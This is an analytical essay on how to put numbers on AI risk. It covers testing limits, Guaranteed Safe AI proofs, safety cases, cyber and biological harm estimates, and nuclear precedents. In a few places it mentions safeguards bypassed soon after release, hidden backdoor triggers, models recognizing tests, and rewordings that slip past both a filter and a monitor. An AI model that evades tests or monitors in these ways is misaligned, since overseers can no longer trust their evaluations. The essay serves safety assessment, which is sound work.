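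Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement after each repair. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. They assumed that this trend, and similar ones in five other programs, would continue until the software was reliable enough. Finding the last bug that needed removing would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

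Their one exception was a system that rarely receives inputs but is quick to test. If it acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 16 days. At the other extreme, if a popular AI model answers a billion requests a day, a developer that wants to promise at most one failure a year needs about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no particular opinion and watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. An observer who concludes from those 1,000 hours that the program will typically last a million must have believed this almost as strongly beforehand.

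Faster computers have helped less than one might hope. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that engineers could now simulate far more tests, but that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are correct. This applies strongly to AI, because nobody can read three million long answers. Developers use other models to grade them, and if the grader never recognizes a kind of failure, more tests will not reveal it.

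### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how well its simpler parts have worked elsewhere. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine this knowledge with the test results. But if the assessor starts from a convenient belief, the conclusion may only reflect that belief. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use a conservative version of the method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only a little prior knowledge, then calculates the result using the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with it.

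They apply the method to driverless cars. The human record in the United States was about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a car needs 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. Suppose the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The pessimistic assumption is that the other 10% belongs to a car just barely worse than a human. That car would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, while one that met the goal would have a 99% chance. The remaining doubt after 69 million clean miles is

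(0.10 × 0.47) / (0.10 × 0.47 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 5%

Prior confidence can therefore cut the required testing by three quarters, but an assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well above the ordinary figure. With this prior knowledge alone, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the original goal.

Software updates remove much of the benefit. If the maker installs a new version after those 69 million miles, and the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes that when cars move to a new environment, the assessor should count a weighted part of the old record instead of all or none of it. Frontier developers replace their models every few months and change who can use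 them and how, so they would constantly need a method like this.

An AI developer would struggle to justify 90% prior confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that stops the vehicle safely and that engineers can check by conventional means. A general-purpose model has no equally simple safe state, and developers have no long record of similar models to judge it against.

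### Why AI models are harder to test

The rule of three assumes independent trials under the conditions of real use. For AI models, both assumptions are doubtful.

Similar inputs tend to trigger the same flaw, so failures come in clusters. Suppose a developer generates three million test prompts by rewording 1,000 basic ones, and that all the versions of a prompt pass or fail together. The developer has in effect run only 1,000 trials, so the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyse what happens when an assessor suspects this sort of dependence. Unless the assessor starts with enough confidence in the system, a long run without failures eventually lowers that confidence, because it may suggest that the tests have missed the inputs where failures cluster.

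Real use also differs from testing. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, its prompts and the tools connected to it. A thousand test conversations without a failure are weak evidence of how the same model will behave once a company has given it access to email and payments. Jackson and colleagues write that classical risk assessment relies on engineers listing in advance the ways a system can fail. They can do that fairly well for a reactor, but not for a system that people use for almost anything.

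Attackers are a separate problem because they don't choose inputs at random. Testing typical requests measures how common dangerous inputs are, but an attacker needs to find only one and can then share it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recount in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that someone with access to a model's training could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't already know it.

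Even a fair test's result depends on how much computing power the tester uses. Models tend to get further in simulated attacks on computer networks when they have a larger computing budget, so a model that appears safe at one budget may not be safe when an attacker uses a larger one. A test that finds no problem is also weaker evidence of safety if the model recognized the test, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns is increasingly common.

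As partial remedies, testers can hire people to attack the model, randomize simulation conditions, or put several safeguards in series. If a filter and a separate monitor each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and they fail independently, only one in a million gets past both. But Butler and Finelli examined this argument for programs that separate teams wrote to do the same job, and found that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. A rewording that gets past an AI filter may well get past an AI monitor with similar training.

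### Guaranteed Safe AI

A mathematical proof needs no sampling because it covers every case, including those no tester would think of. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Programmers have checked its code against a formal description of what it should do. The paper says the method is hard to extend to AI mainly because AI systems often act in surroundings that their designers know only in part, whereas ordinary software runs on a machine that its designers know completely. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) therefore requires a mathematical description of the system's environment, as well as of the system and the property it should have.

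Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Stuart Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, developed this into a research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can inspect.

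If an AI model maintained a hospital's network, the world model would cover the machines, their connections and the effects of each command. The specification might be that no update has more than a one-in-a-million chance of making patient records unavailable for over five minutes. The verifier would allow an update only with a proof that it met this limit. But if the world model left out an old pharmacy server that crashes when another machine restarts, the proof would still be valid and the records could still become unavailable.

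The guarantee can allow for some chance of failure. Replying online to a critic who thought it had to prove that nothing can go wrong, Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can itself contain probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a reliable upper bound on the chance of a violation or, where that is out of reach, an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier gets more computing power. The approach therefore suits a numerical risk limit. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, argues in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that companies should not be allowed to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as they may not sell a drug without them. Drug companies get their numbers from trials, so the comparison supports requiring numbers more than requiring proofs.

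### The dispute over the world model

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, raises two main objections. The first is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The second is that the three-part scheme only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. For machines that manufacture DNA, he says, proving that a sequence is harmless to people would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

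Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, largely concedes the point about parameters. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by his co-author Nora Ammann, he says the aim is not to verify the language model itself. A simpler program, the gatekeeper, would stand between the model and the outside world. The model could run any computation, but it would have to supply a proof with each proposed action. The gatekeeper would only have to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. For DNA, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.

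Limiting DNA machines to a list of approved sequences is a good solution. It makes the problem suitable for proof because the proof doesn't have to model the human body. The drawback is that a researcher with a new, harmless sequence has to wait for the board to approve it, and the board may make mistakes that no proof would catch.

Ammann's own reply is that the world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature itself. If everything in the model is true, a proof based on it also holds in the real world.

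It is hard to make a model both sound and useful. A model that allows for almost anything would be sound, but the gatekeeper would then block almost every action. In a comment under the post, Hatfield-Dodds called the idea of useful, sound models for such problems "risible" and the programme "vaporware". Another commenter asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology, which a gatekeeper would need to stop a chatbot from manipulating people. Nobody in the exchange produced one. These criticisms do not refute Ammann's claim, which is only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it would deal with every risk from AI. The approach looks promising for machines with a narrow range of outputs, but much less so for a model that talks to the public.

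Researchers are also trying to have AI systems learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build, and correct as they go, a model of their surroundings that a verifier can analyse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, cautions that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, since errors in memory, planning or feedback can still lead to a dangerous decision. By the rule of three, to show by sampling that a learned model is wrong in fewer than one situation in a million, researchers would have to compare it with three million real situations and find no errors.

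*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any sound formal system will be unable to verify some sufficiently complex cases, however much computing power it has. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers. These results matter less in practice than they may seem to, because a gatekeeper that refuses whatever it can't certify need not admit a dangerous program, though it will turn away some safe ones.

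### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, a strong objection to all of this was that writing a large computer-checked proof took specialists years. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, working under its staff, finished it in 24 days. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days. Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce.

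The clearest benefit is likely to be in ordinary software. If AI agents can prove in weeks that a hospital's network software lacks certain kinds of security hole, criminals will have fewer holes to exploit, whichever AI model they use. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours this use of formal methods, but not as a substitute for work on making the models themselves safe.

Making proofs easier to produce does not ensure that the specification and the world model are right. Mathematicians agree on what a finite simple group is, and nothing outside the definition can contradict it. People do not agree in the same way on what counts as harm, and a proof checker does not test whether the definition it is given is the right one. When proofs took a lot of work, a company had to choose its specification carefully. Now it could try hundreds of slightly different ones and publish the one that its product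 satisfies, so outside reviewers should probably spend most of their time on the specification.

### Safety cases and confidence in them

A safety case combines tests, proofs and expert judgement, so none of them has to prove the claim alone. The developer states a main claim, such as that the model adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack. It then divides this into smaller claims, such as that the model can't guide a beginner through an attack, that filters stop trained scientists from getting help, and that thieves can't steal the model. The developer has to give evidence for each smaller claim and explain why together they establish the main one. A reviewer can then dispute a particular step, which is hard to do with only a list of test scores. OpenAI has begun to use safety cases.

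Dalrymple and colleagues support quantitative safety cases, whether they rest on testing, theory or both. They cite bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses the conservative Bayesian method for driverless cars and requires that the tests cover the same version of the software as the safety claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which a maker starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation adds to confidence. This works well when early failures are small and the maker can withdraw the product, but badly when a model's weights are already public or the first instance of a danger could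 kill thousands.

The argument is easier to make if less depends on the AI model. Bishop questions whether software needs such extreme reliability in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* Littlewood and Strigini had suggested designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't, and cited British nuclear guidance against assuming that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The hospital might keep offline backups and require a technician to approve major changes. The developer would then only have to show that the model rarely makes a serious mistake, which testing can do.

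Whoever accepts a safety case must also decide how likely it is that the argument itself is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they would now put much more emphasis on this, and that assessors should treat confidence in a claim as a probability. The effect can be large. Suppose a safety case concludes that a model adds 1 in 100,000 a year, and the assessor is 90% confident in it. If the argument is wrong, the safeguards don't work and the model adds 1 in 1,000. The assessor's overall estimate is then

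0.90 × 1/100,000 + 0.10 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/9,000

This is about 11 times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The developer could bring the overall estimate down to 1 in 100,000 by showing a risk of 1 in 200,000 with an argument that the assessor is 99.5% confident in. Refining the safety case's figure without increasing confidence in the argument would barely change the overall estimate.

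Requiring two separate arguments for safety, perhaps one from tests and one from a proof about the safeguards, can increase confidence. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But the two arguments often share an assumption. If both rely on a filter working in real use as it did in the laboratory, and there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, the chance that both are wrong is at least 5%.

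These percentages are judgements, and assessors have had little chance to learn how accurate theirs are. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the software industry had never recorded how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Frontier AI safety cases are newer still, so an assessor who reports 90% confidence in one has almost no past cases to check that figure against.

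## Estimates of AI risk from models and experts

A safety case that puts an AI model's added risk at 1 in 100,000 a year needs a source for that number. Tests can measure only some of the inputs, such as how often the model completes a practice attack. To estimate the total, researchers either build a risk model and estimate each of its parts, or ask experts for the total directly. Most of the risk modelling so far concerns cybercrime, which already causes losses that researchers can at least roughly count.

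### A method in six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure that should end in a claim of this kind: if a model scores above a certain level on a certain test, analysts can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. The steps are:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
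2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total damage.

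*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In one scenario, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, copy their files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

For the baseline, the researchers assumed ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. They split an attempt into stages and multiplied the chances of success. A gang that is already inside has a 65% chance of spreading through the network, for example, and an 80% chance of completing the final encryption. The whole chain succeeds 6.4% of the time. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $550,000 that only 30% of victims pay. The yearly total is

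10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

As a check, they worked out what this would mean for the criminals' income. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which seemed plausible for Russian hackers.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to help estimate the effect of AI. For each of ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers. The levels of ability came from Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real security holes that companies had paid outsiders to find. Neither test fits every part of an attack. For ransom negotiations, the researchers used Cybench, reasoning that it includes cryptography and that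 good encryption might give the gang more leverage.

The nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. They also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were in some cases more than ten times higher than the model's.

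To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The table gives the language model's estimates of yearly damage from the ransomware scenario.

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
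| A model that can do every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and present them as a starting point for others to correct.

More generally, AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. The estimate fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The explanation in the language model's output was that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall is probably an artefact of the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such ranges give too little weight to rare, expensive cases, which lowers the estimated average even if the risk itself is unchanged. For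 example, if an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $101 million, its average cost is $11 million, but an estimator who ignores the expensive case will put the average at $1 million.

One case from 2025 suggests that the baseline could go out of date quickly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in one month. In the ransomware baseline, a gang of ten succeeds about 13 times a year. The case suggests that AI could increase the number of attacks by much more than a few per cent, though it doesn't show what a typical criminal can do.

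Jackson and her co-authors propose using a Bayesian network of conditional probabilities, so that analysts can update their estimates when new evidence arrives. Suppose analysts put the chance that AI has made phishing much more effective at 20%. They then see a jump in stolen passwords that is twice as likely if AI has had this effect as if it hasn't. The network raises the 20% to 33%, and raises the estimates of all the losses that depend on it. The proposal does not give a threshold. It covers AI tools that catch phishing as well as those that write it, whereas the nine-scenario study holds defences constant.

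Rare, very large attacks need separate treatment. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organization GovAI, covers data-destroying programs that spread by themselves, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The main obstacle for attackers is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI asked a small group of security experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers exploit such flaws. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

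### From a hacking exercise to a dollar figure

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated the damage that particular AI models could do. They wanted a common scale for comparing the capability thresholds of different companies. For each of ten types of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it.

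The baseline estimate puts the global cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which serve as a lower bound, were only $16.6 billion.

One test of cyberattack ability requires an AI model to complete a 32-step attack on a practice corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. None of the older models listed, including one from February 2026, had ever finished. With only ten attempts, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

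Ransomware attacks on large companies show how the calculation works. Without AI, Anterola and her co-authors assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. If anyone could use Mythos Preview, they assume 10% more attempts and give those the model's 60% success rate from the exercise:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The other nine types bring the total to $67.9 billion a year. They compare this with the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophe. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them. However, California's figure applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds.

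Anterola and colleagues warn that many of their inputs are their own guesses, including the number of extra attempts, the division of the $500 billion among types of attack, and the effect of access controls. These guesses largely determine the result. About $49.7 billion of the total comes from phishing, business fraud, common malware and ransomware against small companies, and a model's performance on the 32-step exercise doesn't affect that amount. A model that never completed the exercise would add $49.9 billion, and one that always completed it would add $79.9 billion. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, but even a perfect score on the exercise would raise the Mythos Preview estimate by only 18%.

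The 60% success rate is also doubtful, because real companies have defenders. When the researchers instead multiplied estimates for each stage of an intrusion, they got 8.4%. Using that figure would cut the harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. But applying the higher success rate only to the additional attempts makes the estimate too low, because existing gangs could use the model too. If their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, AI would add $32 billion in ransomware damage to large companies instead of $12 billion.

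The estimates for different kinds of access depend even more on assumptions.

| Who can use the model | Harm AI adds per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

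The estimate for vetted access is under $1 billion because the researchers assumed that vetting would cut exposure to unskilled criminals by 99.9% and to the most capable states by 91%. They had no measurements of either reduction, and they describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check rather than something any developer has achieved.

They are most confident that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion a year. This holds across the whole interval for the baseline, from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and also if AI helps defenders cancel out all the additional low-skill crime, which would leave $18.25 billion. With the central baseline, the total would fall below $1 billion only if there were about 68 times fewer extra attempts than assumed. For phishing, that would mean a rise of 0.3% instead of 20%. The conclusion is therefore plausible even though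 the central estimate of $67.9 billion is not reliable.

The $67.9 billion estimate would also be hard to check afterwards. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, also from GovAI, points out that a 20% increase due to AI could add $100 billion a year, but that the data are too incomplete to detect such an increase directly. The $67.9 billion would be a smaller increase, of less than 14%. Anterola and her co-authors sensibly propose a threshold that does not depend on the dollar figure. Extra safeguards would apply as soon as a model can complete the exercise at all with a fixed computing budget.

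### Why the method gave no number for biology

The same formula applies to biological attacks, with deaths in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues decided they could not defend any result. Researchers can count ransomware attacks and correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that researchers would have to guess all three terms of the formula, which are the frequency of attacks, their success rate and the typical casualties.

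The tests are also less informative. An attacker would have to plan the attack, obtain a pathogen, possibly modify it, produce it in a usable form, release it and avoid detection. AI models do very well on written questions about planning. On a test of practical virology problems, the best model scored about 52%, compared with 22% for human experts. In tests, models help much less with the whole process. In Anthropic's trials, people using one of its 2025 models scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory plans as people without it. The ratio was 1.97 for a later model, and Anthropic judged the model after that slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and no existing test measures help with releasing a pathogen.

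Making one stage of an attack easier may matter little if another remains very hard. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly and a 1% chance of doing all the practical work. A model that guarantees a proper plan raises the group's overall chance only from 0.5% to 1%. This is reassuring as long as the practical work stays hard, but Anterola and her co-authors think laboratory automation and biological design software are already making it easier. Attackers may also have several ways to complete a stage. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27%, so an analyst who considers only one route will understate the risk.

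For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts directly for their estimates. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. If the ceiling for AI-caused events of this size were 1 in 10,000 a year, the increase of 1.2 percentage points would be 120 times the ceiling, and the 0.1-point increase remaining after both measures would be ten times the ceiling.

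These forecasts are useful for comparing policies because the same people judged the risk with and without safeguards. They don't solve the problem that stopped Anterola and her co-authors, since the experts had no more attacks to learn from than anyone else. Experts who can't estimate the chance of each stage may not be any better at estimating the overall risk.

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and her co-authors set a threshold based on the pace of progress instead of estimating harm. The threshold is five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher on a combined index of tests than a model Anthropic had released 134 days before, a pace about 2.7 times the trend. Anyone with the scores can check this, but it doesn't measure how dangerous faster progress would be.

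### Estimates of catastrophe and extinction

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. The highest estimate shown was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put the chance above 5% for every risk.

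These percentages are hard to interpret because "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to institutions on a similar scale. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A 20% rise in cybercrime would be enough to meet that threshold in one year. An expert who expected such a rise could have given the same percentage as one who expected a mass-casualty attack.

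The estimates also look odd when combined. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Overlap between the categories lowers this figure, since an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Still, experts who answer 24 separate questions may never consider what their answers imply together. The study's organizers describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The percentages are probably more useful for ranking risks than for setting a limit.

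Estimates of extinction risk concern a single outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, or 10,000 times a ceiling of one in a million a year. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites, put the risk at roughly 3% for the whole century. That is about 0.04% a year, or 400 times the ceiling.

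A sceptic would have to be very confident that Hubinger is wrong to conclude that the risk is below such a low ceiling. Someone who gives his estimate a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise sees no risk, should put the yearly risk at about 1 in 10,000, which is still 100 times the ceiling.

Hubinger's 10% estimate doesn't imply that any particular release breaks the ceiling. He judged current models to be low-risk, so most of the 10% must come from systems that don't exist yet. His estimate also covers what all developers may do over ten years, while a regulator deciding on a release needs to know how much risk one model adds. A model could add very little risk directly and still matter because it helps its developer build the next one. No published estimate separates these effects.

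### Objections to the estimates

A figure such as $67.9 billion can be mistaken for a measurement, and officials may repeat it without its caveats. Murray and colleagues reply that exact numbers let critics see which input they disagree with. Someone who thinks there are 30 ransomware gangs instead of ten can change that input, which triples the baseline.

This argument is a good defence of publishing numbers, but it doesn't show that regulators can use them to decide whether an AI model passes. Suppose the limit for the ransomware scenario were $500 million a year. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely value of $103 million would pass easily, while the 95th percentile of $1.75 billion would fail. A rule would have to specify which figure counts, and that choice would matter more than most improvements to the risk model. Murray and colleagues describe an alternative that uses broad bands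 of probability instead of exact values, but a developer near the edge of a band would have the same dispute over whether its model passes.

Multiplying estimates can also compound their errors. If ten estimates are each 20% too high, their product is about six times the correct value. Errors in different directions partly cancel, and if each estimate were equally likely to be 20% too high or too low, the product would typically be wrong by less than a factor of two. But experts tend to be wrong in the same direction when they share the same view of what AI can do. The ransomware study accounts for some of this by drawing every value in a run from the same expert, so that one person's pessimism affects the whole chain, but it can't account for an error that all nine experts share.

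It may be better to ask experts for total losses directly than to calculate them from a chain of estimates. An expert asked about next year's losses can account for how attackers and defenders adapt to each other. A chain that multiplies fixed numbers of gangs and attempts leaves this out unless its designer included it. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they probably disagree about the chain's design, which questions about individual steps don't reveal.

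People find narrow questions easier to answer, and experts who give a single total may have different attacks in mind. A hospital also can't use a total to decide whether to spend its money on keeping intruders out or on stopping them from spreading. But experts have trouble with narrow questions too. One member of the ransomware panel gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

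The best approach is probably to ask the same panel for estimates of each part of the chain and for a direct overall estimate, then investigate any large difference. If the chain gives $100 million and the experts' direct answers average $1 billion, either the chain has left something out or the experts are picturing something else. For a legal limit, the chain also has the advantage that a developer can challenge its individual parts, which isn't possible with an expert's overall impression.

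The people making the estimates may also have an interest in the answer. Developers have a reason to report low risks for their own models, but their staff may gain from describing the technology as extremely powerful. Safety organizations find it easier to raise money when the danger seems large. Some of the panel in the 272-expert study may have had commercial or policy interests, and an Australian bank funded it. The organizers kept answers anonymous, published the data, and report that the bank had no influence on the results. These measures make it harder for one interested person to sway the rest, but they do less to prevent selection bias, since people who already worry about AI may be more willing to spend hours answering questions about its dangers.

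Scoring forecasters on their past accuracy would be a more direct remedy. Forecasts of whether a new model will complete the 32-step exercise can be checked within months, and Anterola and colleagues expect that incident reports required by European and Californian law could improve the figures for cybercrime. Forecasters who did well on such questions would deserve more weight in estimates of next year's ransomware losses. Their record would be much weaker evidence about extinction, because no forecaster can build a record of correctly predicting it.

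## The record of numerical safety limits in nuclear power and aviation

People who propose numerical limits on AI risk usually cite nuclear power and aviation as precedents. Regulators in both industries have worked with such limits for decades, and there have been enough reactor meltdowns and aircraft crashes to check some of the predictions. But in the United States, neither industry's regulator accepts a risk estimate alone as proof that a design is safe.

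### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

Early reactor designers could not calculate how likely a meltdown was. They assumed a list of accidents and built in generous margins against them, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. Probabilistic risk assessment, which came into use in the 1970s, estimates the chance of a meltdown from the rates of smaller failures, which happen often enough to measure. Analysts start with the accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, drawing them as a fault tree. They multiply the probabilities when several things must all fail, and add them when any one failure is enough, though adding is accurate only when the probabilities are small.

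Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years. It then needs at least one of its two diesel generators to run the cooling pumps, and each generator fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a one in five chance of not restoring power before the fuel melts. The yearly chance of a meltdown by this route is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 1 in 250,000

This assumes that the generators fail independently. If contaminated fuel or some other shared cause also disables both of them one time in 500, the answer rises to about 1 in 42,000. If, once in 1,000 years, a flood cuts the grid connection, disables both generators and keeps the crew from restoring power, that adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, however reliable the generators are. Something close to this happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami it caused flooded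 the generators.

The first full assessment of this kind was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. It put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Its summary compared the danger from reactors to that from meteorites, and critics thought this far too confident. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979, and two months later the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

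Both sides could claim support from the accident. The study had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, and Three Mile Island began with a valve that stuck open and operators who misread the situation. But poor instruments in the control room helped mislead the operators, and the study had left out this problem.

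### What the nuclear limits measure

Official investigators of the accident urged the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. The goals it adopted in 1986 concern the people who live near a plant:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

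Industry guidance for new reactor types converts these percentages to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 per plant per year.

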